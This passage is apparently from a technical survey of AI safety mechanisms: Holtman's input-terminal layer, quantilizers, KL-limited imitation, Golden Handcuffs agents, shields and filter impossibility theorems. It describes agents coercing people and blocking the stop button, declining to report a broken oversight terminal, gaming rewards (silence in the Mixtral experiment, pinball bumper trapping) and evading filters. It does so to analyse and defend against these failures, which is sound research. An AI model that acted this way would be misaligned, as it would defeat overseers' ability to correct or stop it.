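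The structure guarantees that the agent is indifferent to future signals from the terminal, whatever learner it uses. The broader claim that the agent has no reason to guard the physical button or terminal holds only if the learner predicts well enough.

### The cost of planning as if nothing will change

Under S1, the agent always plans as if its current goal were permanent, even when it can predict the date of the next change. Holtman calls this "bureaucratic blindness". He compares the agent to a government agency that keeps granting solar panel subsidies under the existing rules until a new policy takes effect, although its staff know the grants are failing.

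In another version of the car factory, the agent can pause production once to build extra machinery for petrol cars. When this option came at step 6, just before the upload, the agent with the layer built the machinery and never used it. An agent without the layer built it only if it could at least make up for the lost production before the change.

Holtman argues that such blindness can be useful. Companies often tell a project team to assume that its budget and goals will stay the same. A team that plans on this assumption wastes some work if the project is cancelled, but it does not spend resources lobbying managers to continue the project.

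Maintenance is a more serious problem. In a further simulation, the machinery for electric cars breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops to service it at step 3. The agent without the layer serviced the machinery because it expected to need it later. The agent with the layer skipped the maintenance, since a permanent petrol-car factory has no use for electric-car machinery. After the upload, it built electric cars until the machinery broke and then did nothing.

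A designer can correct this through the payload function. Holtman added a 10,000-point penalty that applied whenever the agent could no longer earn at least 5 points by building electric cars, and the agent then did the maintenance. The same method can preserve other abilities if the designer lists possible future goals and adds a penalty for each. But people have to think of those goals in advance. If making paperclips is not on the list, the agent may scrap the equipment it would need to make them.

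Other parts of the payload function can create pressure on people. If it penalizes uncertainty about how many cars the factory will produce, the agent benefits from making the factory's workers and suppliers more predictable. The agent is indifferent to how they use the terminal, but not to when they take holidays or whether they go on strike. Holtman warns that this pressure could become incompatible with human freedom or dignity, and suggests using the terminal to change the penalty if it does.

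Coercion is the most dangerous of these indirect incentives. An agent that makes paperclips might predict that people will make more of them if it threatens to kill anyone who refuses. In its planning world the button does not stop the agent, but the people there still believe it does and may try to press it instead of giving in. The threat therefore works better if the agent first blocks access to the button. The agent then does the same in the real world, where the button would have stopped it.

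Holtman suggests that overseers watch for attempts at coercion. If the agent predicts that the overseers would always reach the button first, it has no reason to try. If it predicts that coercion would succeed, its expected reward may rise above U_max, and the power limit may stop it before it acts. Holtman acknowledges that the agent is unsafe if neither of these happens.

The designer could also edit the planning world so that the people in it have powerful weapons, which should make the agent less willing to start a fight. Holtman warns that this might make an agent with an input terminal more dangerous. The sabotage simulation suggests that this could happen because the terminal has no effect in that agent's planning world. The people there may therefore attack the agent, and the agent prepares for their attack in the real world.

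An indifferent agent also has no reason to repair a broken terminal, as a corrigible agent would, or even to report the damage, because it expects the same reward whether or not new payload functions can reach it. Someone else therefore has to check for faults such as a failed cable to the terminal.

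## Staying close to a trusted policy, or handing control back to it

Holtman's input terminal lets people replace a bad payload function, but the agent pursues that function until they do. Shields and verifiers hold an agent to a safety specification, which somebody has to write. Two other mechanisms replace the specification with a *trusted policy*, which the designers assume to be safe. It is often a person's policy, such as the way experienced pharmacists order drugs. A *quantilizer* chooses among the better actions that the trusted policy might take. The *Golden Handcuffs* agent maximises reward but hands control to the trusted policy when its own predictions become bad enough.

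### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists order 20 units of a drug on 50% of days, 30 units on 40%, 60 units on 9.99%, and 3,000 units on 0.01%. An order for 3,000 leaves neighbouring hospitals with none, but the utility function counts only this hospital's stock-outs, so larger orders rank higher. A maximiser orders 3,000 units every day. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer samples from the top tenth of these orders, those for 60 and 3,000 units, so it orders 60 units with probability 99.9% and 3,000 with probability 0.1%.

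The general bound has a short proof. Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Picking from the top tenth makes the actions there up to ten times as likely and rules out the rest, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = E_D[c] / q

If c is 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, a risk of 1 in 10,000 under the trusted policy becomes at most 1 in 1,000 with q = 0.1. The large orders reach this limit exactly.

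The proof uses no facts about the ranking, so the class 𝓛 contains every learner that can rank actions, including one that ranks the most harmful actions first. Nobody has to write down c or D either. The mechanism can draw 1,000 actions from the trusted policy, let the learner rank them, and pick one of the top 100 at random. Each draw is action a with probability D(a), and the mechanism picks any given draw with probability at most 1/100, so the probability that it picks a is at most 1,000 × D(a)/100, or 10 D(a).

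No other strategy with the same bound achieves a higher expected utility. The bound must hold for every possible cost, including one that is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, so no such strategy can make any action more than 1/q times as likely. Under that cap, expected utility is highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as the cap allows, which is what the quantilizer gives them.

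Keeping the risk bound useful limits how ingenious a quantilizer can be. Suppose the pharmacists would think of a brilliant plan once in a million tries. A quantilizer chooses that plan reliably only if q is about one in a million. The bound on a 1-in-10,000 risk is then 100, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. Under the figures above, the pharmacists order 60 units or more on a tenth of days. If the days are independent, the chance that they do so on five given days in a row is 1 in 100,000. A quantilizer that chooses separately each day places an order that large every day. If five such orders in a row exhaust a regional supplier, the quantilizer makes that outcome 100,000 times more likely, even though each day's choice stays within the tenfold limit. The designer can restore the limit by quantilizing whole five-day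 plans, but then the trusted policy has to supply whole plans. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

MIRI also warns about ordinary actions whose expected utility is very high or very low. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, makes this problem precise. Let the hidden reward be everything that the designer cares about but left out of the utility function, and suppose that under the trusted policy it averages at least −k. If the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer loses at most k/q of it on average. If it can be as high as c, the possible loss grows by

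(1 − q)c / q

With q = 0.1, c = 1 and k = 0, that is 9 points. The pharmacists' choices may do hidden good on some days and hidden harm on others that cancel out, while the quantilizer selects mainly the harmful choices. Carey proves that if hidden rewards have no upper or lower limit, only exact imitation of the trusted policy keeps any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. One agent, rewarded for how far right its car was, stayed on the right-hand hill and never drove to the finish. Another, rewarded for leaning forward, leaned until its robot fell over. A third, playing pinball, trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points, which Carey treated as cheating. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the human demonstrations that scored best on the flawed reward.

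On the true objective, the quantilizers beat the reward-maximising agents in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, they did substantially better than plain imitation with the robot, but they did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball. The guarantee applied only to pinball, because the hidden reward had no upper limit in the other two tasks. The trained networks only approximate a quantilizer, so they may break the rule Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, on which the proof depends.

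### When the trusted policy is a learned imitation

People cannot supply a thousand sample actions for every decision, so developers usually train a model to imitate them. Language models are the largest example. When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, they add a penalty or limit that keeps it close to the original text predictor, called the *base policy*.

The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy π and a base policy β,

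KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) ln( π(a)/β(a) )

The KL divergence, measured in nats, is 0 if the policies are identical and infinite if π might take an action that β never would. A quantilizer's divergence from the trusted policy is at most ln(1/q), or about 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. But a KL limit is much looser than a quantilizer because it restricts only an average. A policy within 2.3 nats of the trusted one can raise a 0.01% risk to about 32%, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.1%.

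*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit can fail altogether when β is an imitation. Let τ be the trusted policy. Training makes KL(τ‖β) small and the limit keeps KL(π‖β) small, but KL(π‖τ) can still be infinite. Suppose nurses never lock the ward's doors, but the imitation has too little data to rule out locking them and gives it a probability of 0.5%. KL(τ‖β) is then only 0.005. An agent that copies the imitation exactly has KL(π‖β) = 0, but it locks the doors with probability 0.5%, so KL(π‖τ) is infinite.

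An optimiser can do far worse than copy such errors. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal Bayesian imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*. Its hypotheses include every computable rule for what the trusted policy does next. A rule whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler rules count for more.

Suppose the hospital has never had a power cut. For every rule about how the staff behave, the imitator also considers a variant that is identical until the first power cut and then does whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. If the variant's program is 20 bits longer, its weight is at least 2⁻²⁰, or about one-millionth, of the original's. The two rules make identical predictions until a power cut happens, so earlier data cannot change this ratio. When the power fails, the imitator therefore assigns at least about a millionth of its probability to the reward-maximising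 plan. An agent can then follow that plan for the rest of its life with a total penalty of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats.

In the theorem, E is any event that has just happened for the first time, U is the utility function, and v is any value below the best achievable one. Some policy worth more than v has a divergence from the imitator, in bits, of at most

K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x, ξ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant. The bound does not depend on how safely the trusted policy behaves or how long the agent runs.

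More training data helps very little, because it makes power cuts familiar but some other simple event will still be new. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

They looked for the same effect in a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a chat while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored how positive each reply was, and that score was the agent's reward. Mixtral was also the base policy, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token transcript.

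When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from Mixtral, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and short turns left room for more rewards. Most of the divergence occurred in the first few turns, after which Mixtral itself predicted further silence. With 10 nats, the agent succeeded in staying silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the unmodified Mixtral's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

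A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to adopt a behaviour that the base policy gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people being imitated, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the imitation. In longer chats with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

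The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is itself a simple behaviour, whereas the theorem concerns behaviour that is simple to describe because it maximises a simple reward. Mixtral is also far from an ideal Bayesian imitator. Still, the experiment shows that a fairly tight KL limit can permit behaviour that the base policy would rarely produce and that people would probably never produce.

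As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses gives. Suppose three hypotheses about the staff remain plausible during the power cut:

| Action | First | Second | Third | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call an engineer | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lock the doors | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

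The lowest probabilities add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks a person for help. If one of the plausible hypotheses is true, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy does. Each ratio π(a)/β(a) is then at least π(a)/τ(a), so any policy within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within b nats of the trusted policy. If the true hypothesis was included at the start, the designer can make the plausibility test lenient enough that this hypothesis always stays in the plausible set with as high a probability as desired. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time.

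Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for realistic tasks. An ensemble of neural networks might approximate the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss a hypothesis that matters.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

The twin hypotheses that defeat a KL limit can also make an agent cautious if they describe the world instead of the trusted policy and predict disaster instead of reward. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) use this idea to build an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose hypotheses about the world also allow rewards as low as −L.

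With L = 99, a scheme that pays 1 but has a 5% chance of −99 is worth

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−99) = −4

so the agent prefers a familiar course that pays 0.9. After long experience of good rewards, a new scheme can gain it at most a little and might lose it a great deal.

The agent also has one or more *mentors*, which are trusted policies that can take over at any time. They may be people or trusted AI systems. Let V be the highest discounted reward that the agent predicts it can earn from now on, scaled so that a constant reward of r has the value r. At each step t:

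1. If a mentor is partway through a turn, it continues.
2. Otherwise, with probability η(t) = t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor starts a turn of H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.
3. If no such turn starts and V ≤ −1, a mentor acts for this step.
4. In all other cases, the agent takes the action with the highest predicted value.

If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −99 forever no matter what it does, V is at most 1 − 100p, so a probability of 2% is enough to trigger the handover in step 3. The agent explores deliberately through the random turns in step 2. An agent that explored thoroughly enough on its own to find the best policy would eventually try ruinous actions too, so Ebtekar and Cohen leave exploration to the mentors.

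These random turns are frequent at first. With γ = 0.9, mentors control more than half of the steps around step 1,000, about a fifth around step one million, and about 3% around step one billion. The safety handovers have a fixed limit. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps with V ≤ −1 is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true description of its environment. If that description takes 1,000 bits, L = 99 and γ = 0.9, the limit is about 686,000 steps. It exists because hypotheses that predict negative rewards lose weight each time the rewards turn out not to be negative.

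### How well it performs

The regret theorem compares the agent with its mentors. It bounds the expected number of steps, among the first T, at which some regularly consulted mentor could expect to earn at least ε more than the agent. For every ε > 0, this number grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so as a share of all steps it shrinks to zero. The theorem compares what the agent and the mentor could each expect to earn from the situation the agent has already reached, so it does not count losses that neither could now undo.

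The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing exploration against learning. If a Bayesian learner gives the truth a starting weight of w, its expected total squared prediction error over all time is at most ln(1/w). Because mentors take over at random, the agent's errors about what a mentor would achieve also appear in its overall predictions, scaled down in proportion to η. The squared errors about mentors can therefore total on the order of 1/η². If η = t^(−a), this total grows to the order of T^(2a) by step T, while exploring takes roughly T^(1 − a) steps. The two are equal at a = 1/3, where both are T^(2/3).

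The constants in the bound are very large. With one mentor, L = 99 and a 1,000-bit environment, one term is about 28 million × T^(2/3). The bound applies to a sum of squared gaps that cannot exceed T, so it is uninformative until T exceeds 10²². The agent may do much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Leaving unprecedented events to a mentor

The safety theorem covers any event E that a program can recognise from the history so far and the action about to be taken, such as "this order is for more than 1,000 units". Let K(E) be the length of the shortest such program in bits. There is a constant C such that, if

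L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

the agent's own reward-maximising policy never causes E until a mentor has done so. This holds with certainty, and the designer does not have to write E down. The pharmacy's verifier would have passed the order for 3,000 units, but a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough L would leave the first order of that size to a pharmacist.

The proof uses twins again. For every description of the world that fits the history, the agent also considers one that is "the same until E happens, and then a reward of −L for ever". Suppose this addition takes 20 bits. The twins then hold at least 2⁻²⁰ of the agent's total belief, and since they predict the same as the originals until E happens, no experience without E can reduce that share. The value of an action that causes E is therefore at most

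1 − (L + 1)/2²⁰

which is −1 or less once L reaches about 2.1 million. When the agent acts for itself, V is above −1, and it takes an action with that value. It cannot be one that causes E. If every available action would cause E, then V is −1 or less and a mentor acts.

The agent's caution fades as an event becomes familiar. If L is 16 times the size the theorem requires, the agent may not cause any of the first three occurrences of E but may cause the fourth.

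Safety against complicated events requires a very large L, which doubles with each extra bit in E. A 125-byte program has 1,000 bits and would require an L above 10³⁰⁰, and the limit on safety handovers grows in proportion to L. Even some disasters that are easy to name need long programs. A program has to predict fires to recognise "this action will start a fire within an hour" from the history alone.

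Unlike a shield's guarantee, this one covers very general environments but only one learner. The environments may depend on the whole history, have infinitely many states and allow irreversible mistakes. The class 𝓛 contains only an exact Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment and plans perfectly, which no computer can run. A programmer could put the same handover rule around a neural network that predicts its own rewards, but the theorem would no longer apply. If the network confidently predicted a reward of 0.95 for an action nobody had tried, the rule would not call the mentor.

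Ebtekar and Cohen also assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. The regret theorem and the limit on handovers depend on this assumption, but the proof about unprecedented events does not. Without the assumption, the agent might remain safe by handing control to its mentors most of the time.

### The earlier pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already proved a similar safety result for a more complicated agent. That agent collects its descriptions of the world, starting with the most probable, until their total probability exceeds β. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those descriptions.

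Suppose the agent gives four descriptions probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%, and β = 0.95. It keeps the first three. One plan earns 1 under the first two descriptions but 0 under the third, so its worst case is 0. The agent prefers a plan that earns 0.7 under all three, even though the first plan has a higher average.

The agent decides when to consult its mentor by drawing one description of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It defers if, were both accurate, the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

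Cohen and Hutter consider an event E that has never happened and a twin of the true environment in which all rewards are 0 after E. As long as the agent keeps this twin in its set, causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The probability that the agent never causes E before the mentor does is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c·w)

where w is the truth's starting weight and c is the twin's weight relative to it. With w = 1/1,000,000 and c = 1/1,000, reducing the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999999999. The bound therefore depends on how complicated the real environment is, whereas the Golden Handcuffs condition on L depends only on E.

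The 2020 agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and makes requests less and less often, but Cohen and Hutter prove no rate for either. The Golden Handcuffs agent has a proven rate and can learn from several mentors. It also uses a wider range of possible rewards instead of searching for a worst case.

The earlier paper also shows that a pessimistic agent can do more than copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses the better action more than half of the time in the long run. Both actions are familiar, so the agent's caution does not prevent this.

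### The cost of avoiding everything new

Golden Handcuffs does not distinguish good novelty from bad. If curing a disease counts as a simple event that no mentor can bring about, the agent won't bring it about either. Even a time step can count as novel. Step 2²⁰ has a very short description, so with a large enough L a mentor takes over at that step even if nothing unusual is happening. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more capable or adventurous mentors could extend what the agent may do, if someone can verify that those mentors are safe.

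They have not tested the agent, and they say experiments must show whether any L gives a useful balance between safety and performance. They hope existing machine-learning techniques can approximate the agent, because some research suggests that neural networks succeed by approximating Solomonoff induction. But a network that only roughly matches the ideal learner could fail to assign disaster the small probability on which the safety proof depends.

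Like Holtman's agent, this one plans as if nobody will override it. Ebtekar and Cohen expect their design to be more robust because the agent's own predictions trigger the handover, so a mentor can respond to a failure that no operator has noticed. The mentor may still be unable to stop a successor the agent has already built without the handcuffs.

The system's safety depends on the mentors never causing the bad event. This assumption is stronger than it appears, because a mentor takes over in whatever situation the agent has reached. A pharmacist who orders safely when she has managed the stockroom herself may make a serious mistake if she suddenly has to take over after months of orders she would never have placed.

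## What generality costs in strength

Each of the mechanisms described so far gives its guarantee under different conditions. The table sets them side by side.

| Mechanism | Learners covered | Assumed about the environment | Property promised | Holds from | Stops applying if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Any that outputs a fixed policy without access to the test data | Later trips resemble the test trips | A bad policy passes with probability at most δ | Release of the policy | Conditions change after the test |
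| Shield | Any source of proposed actions | The model allows everything the environment can do | The specification always holds | The first training step | The brakes are weaker than in the model |
| CaMeL | Any pair of language models | Tools label their data correctly | Untrusted data cannot change the program, and every tool call satisfies its rule | The first tool call | The user's request contains a stranger's text |
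| Verifier with a world model | Any that can submit a plan with a certificate | The model covers every effect that matters | The plan meets the specification with a stated probability | The start of the plan, until the certificate expires | Failures that the model treats as independent share a cause |
| Safe interruption | Q-learning, Safe Sarsa and one idealised agent | For the first two, a finite MDP in which every state stays reachable | The learner's own policy converges to the best uninterrupted behaviour | Only in the limit | An action does permanent damage |
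| Holtman's layer | Any that makes predictions in the required format | Nothing | The agent's choice does not depend on who controls future signals | The first step | The planner searches only approximately |
| Quantilizer | Any that ranks actions | Nothing | Expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's | The first decision | A flawed imitation replaces the trusted policy |
| Golden Handcuffs | One exact Bayesian planner | Nothing, for the safety theorem | The agent never causes a sufficiently simple event before a mentor does | The first step | A neural network replaces the exact planner |

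In the six rows that allow almost any learner, the designer has to supply something else. A shield or a verifier needs a world model and a specification, and a quantilizer needs a trusted policy. The held-out test needs conditions that stay the same. CaMeL needs a rule for every tool, and Holtman's layer needs a learner whose predictions fit into a hand-written planner. A better learner doesn't remove these requirements, so if the hospital buys a new network for its cart, somebody still has to measure the brakes.

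### Learners, environments and properties

Guarantees differ in how many learners and environments they cover and in how strong a property they establish. A short argument shows why no mechanism can maximize all three.

Suppose a mechanism has no information about its environment and lets the learner steer a cart left or right. In one possible environment, only turning left causes a disaster, and in another, only turning right does. Some learner makes the wrong turn in each environment, so the mechanism can't guarantee that the disaster never happens for every combination of learner and environment. Removing the choice doesn't help, because a mechanism that always stops the cart would block a fire exit in some other environment.

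A guarantee about outcomes must therefore apply to fewer learners, apply to fewer environments or be weaker. Shields work only in some environments, and the Golden Handcuffs guarantee covers only some learners. Even with that restriction, Ebtekar and Cohen hold that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee safety without outside guidance. In their design, mentors provide this guidance, and a mentor only has to know one safe action, not recognise every catastrophic one. Quantilizers work with any learner in any environment, but they only limit risk to a multiple of the trusted policy's risk. Holtman's layer is equally general, but its property describes the agent's calculation rather than outcomes.

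Designers can make the same trades within one mechanism. The vehicle's shield covers more environments if its model allows for worn brakes, but the vehicle then has to keep farther from the wall. A shield with a risk budget can handle an unknown chance of ice because it no longer guarantees that the vehicle will never crash.

Performance guarantees are also weaker when they are more general. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) studies Thompson sampling, in which an agent repeatedly draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were true. Leike proved that the value of the agent's policy approaches the best achievable value in a very broad class of environments. To prove the stronger result that total regret grows more slowly than time, he had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

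Suppose an agent falls into a trap, such as a lift shaft, on its first day and from then on earns one point a day less than an agent that avoided it. Its regret reaches 1,000 points after 1,000 days and keeps growing at the same rate. But no policy could earn more from the bottom of the shaft, so the agent is already acting optimally by the weaker standard.

### The system that never acts

If people compared these mechanisms only by how rarely they violate a specification, an inactive system would often win. A cart that never moves spills no trays, so it passes the held-out test whatever learner it uses. A parked vehicle never leaves its shield's winning region, and an assistant that calls no tools breaks none of CaMeL's rules. Doing nothing is not safe in every sense, however, since a pharmacy that orders nothing runs out of the drug.

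The comparison therefore has to include usefulness, which is harder to prove for every learner than safety is. Some learners request nothing but a stop, and a filter that allows every safe request will approve that one every time. A designer can prove for every learner that the filter blocks no more than it must, as Alshiekh and colleagues did for shields. A mechanism can guarantee more only if it contains a competent policy of its own, such as the old policy that the cart keeps when a new one fails its test.

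Otherwise, the amount of useful work done depends on the learner, so people have to measure it. For example, the filters for the simulated drone helped learners that flew badly, but most of the filters held back a learner that already flew safely. A single usefulness score for each row of the table would hide this difference.

A measure of usefulness can be too weak to distinguish useful policies from useless ones. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike proved that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto optimal, even the policy of never acting, because some environments reward only inaction. A comparison with a mentor, like the regret theorem for Golden Handcuffs, is more informative because an inactive agent fails it wherever the mentor can earn clearly more by acting.

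### What no general test can decide

Several theorems limit what safety mechanisms can do, and people often cite them for more than they prove. The best known is Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) points out that a limit on the size of a program's description is easy to check and falls outside the theorem. The theorem also rules out only tests that work for every program and always give a definite answer. A test that may answer "don't know" can be perfectly reliable whenever it answers "safe", and the filters that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed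 use tests of this kind.

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this reasoning to harm. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and floods a hospital ward if it finds one. Knowing for certain whether this program causes harm would settle Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Now replace the search with any program T running on any input. The combined program causes harm exactly when T finishes. A perfect test for harm could therefore determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

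To extend this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could simulate any program on any input. They call the machine containable if a control strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They conclude that nobody can compute when to contain it.

The words "and lets it act otherwise" in this definition exclude a controller that stops everything, but they also exclude one that stops all harmful actions and a few harmless ones. A valve controller that refuses every request to flood the ward is safe against the number-searching program, and it doesn't have to solve any problem about prime numbers. The theorem rules out perfect prediction of harm, but a filter on actions only has to recognise a forbidden action when the program requests it.

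Alfonseca and colleagues also argue that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, and that such restrictions would make a machine useless against epidemics, poverty or climate change. That may be right, but it is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, which nobody has to accept. Developers can instead start with a finite set of parts that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This produces an infinite family of systems, each with its own proof. Rice's theorem still applies to programs outside this family.

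Melo and colleagues also describe a wrapper that works much like a post-posed shield. A *judge function* J(i, o) returns 1 if output o is acceptable for input i, and 0 otherwise. If the model always finishes its computation, the wrapper can run the judge on each output and replace any that fails with a fixed output that passes. Every final output then passes the judge, whatever the model has learned. They acknowledge that the replacement outputs may make the system less accurate, and that writing the judge is the main difficulty.

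A single pass through a neural network meets the requirement to finish because it takes a fixed number of steps, but an agent calls its network in a loop that may never end. Judging each output separately isn't enough, because a judge might approve every step of a harmful sequence. A counter that stops the loop after a set number of steps makes the agent's behaviour decidable again, though deciding it can still take an impractical amount of computation. Real computers have finitely many states, which makes their behaviour decidable in principle, but a computer with one megabit of memory has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them, too many to check one by one.

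Gumbau Mezquita objects that a certificate for today's system may not cover the system after it modifies itself. In an unrefereed preprint, he applies Rice's theorem to the question of whether a modification preserves safety, and concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can have a lasting certificate. He says practical containment requires choosing whether to give up open-ended self-modification, timely verification or exact guarantees.

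The undecidability claim is plausible for arbitrary modifications, but the conclusion is too broad for mechanisms outside the learner. Each update changes the behaviour of a learner inside a shield but not the shield itself, so the shield's proof still holds. The objection is much stronger against a system that can rewrite its own safety mechanism or build a successor without one.

### Agents that must try everything

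A promise of excellent performance can itself make an agent dangerous. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

V*(history so far) − V^π(history so far) → 0 with probability 1

where V* is the best value achievable from the agent's current situation and V^π is the value of its own policy. Such agents exist in theory, at least for agents with a bounded planning horizon, as *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows.

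In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that if an agent is guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, then for any event E, with probability 1 either E happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning the agent stops getting recognisable chances to cause it. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal rewards for ever. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an autopilot that could not crash its plane would have lost most of its control over the plane.

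Suppose the cart has driven down the stairs three times and never does so again. Some computable environment matches everything the cart has experienced so far but gives maximal reward for ever after a fourth descent. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the cart must eventually try the stairs again. The same reasoning applies after the fourth descent and every later one, and to every other computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the cart, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and with unlimited attempts this falls to zero.

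The theorem leaves several possibilities open. A designer can assume that every mistake is reversible, as the safe-interruption theorem for Q-learning does, and then trying everything does no lasting harm. But in a building with stairs this assumption is false. An agent can also settle for less than optimal performance. In an example from the paper, one action always pays 1/2, while another pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else never pays at all. After a failed attempt at step 100, a Bayesian agent gives a probability of only 1/103 to the second action ever paying. With γ = 0.9, another attempt is worth at most

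102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than the 0.5 from the familiar action, so the agent stops exploring. It stays out of trouble, but it will miss the higher reward if there is one.

The paper's solution is an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor, as the Golden Handcuffs agent does. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, but it is not guaranteed to perform optimally, and its safety while exploring depends on the mentor's.

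### Filters that cannot recognise harm

Language models raise another difficulty, because a filter may have to judge whether a text is harmful. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, studied filters that have no access to a model's internals. They required the filter to accept a wide variety of harmless prompts, which excludes the trivial filter that rejects everything.

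Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models provably have no working prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model, because such a filter cannot tell some prompts that lead to harmful outputs from harmless ones. A separate theorem shows that for every model, there is another model and a standard of harm such that no efficient output filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

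These theorems concern what can exist, and Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. The theorems are therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that a text filter will work with every possible model, but they do not show that filters fail with any particular model in use.

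Ball and colleagues go further than their theorems support when they conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe, because the theorems don't rule out filters for every kind of specification. They acknowledge that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. A shield can compare a requested speed with a distance, and CaMeL can check whether a recipient may read a file. Neither check requires interpreting the learner's text. The results matter most for specifications such as "give no harmful advice", which no list of permitted tool calls can express.

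The theorems also do not rule out filters that can examine the model's internals, but they provide no evidence that a working one exists.

### What knowing the network adds

A proof about a specific network can establish things that no learner-independent theorem can. A speed limiter guarantees that the cart never goes too fast, but not that it moves at all. If engineers could prove that the cart's network always outputs a target speed of at least walking pace when the sensors show a clear corridor, they would also have a guarantee of usefulness. But they would need a new proof each time they retrained the network.

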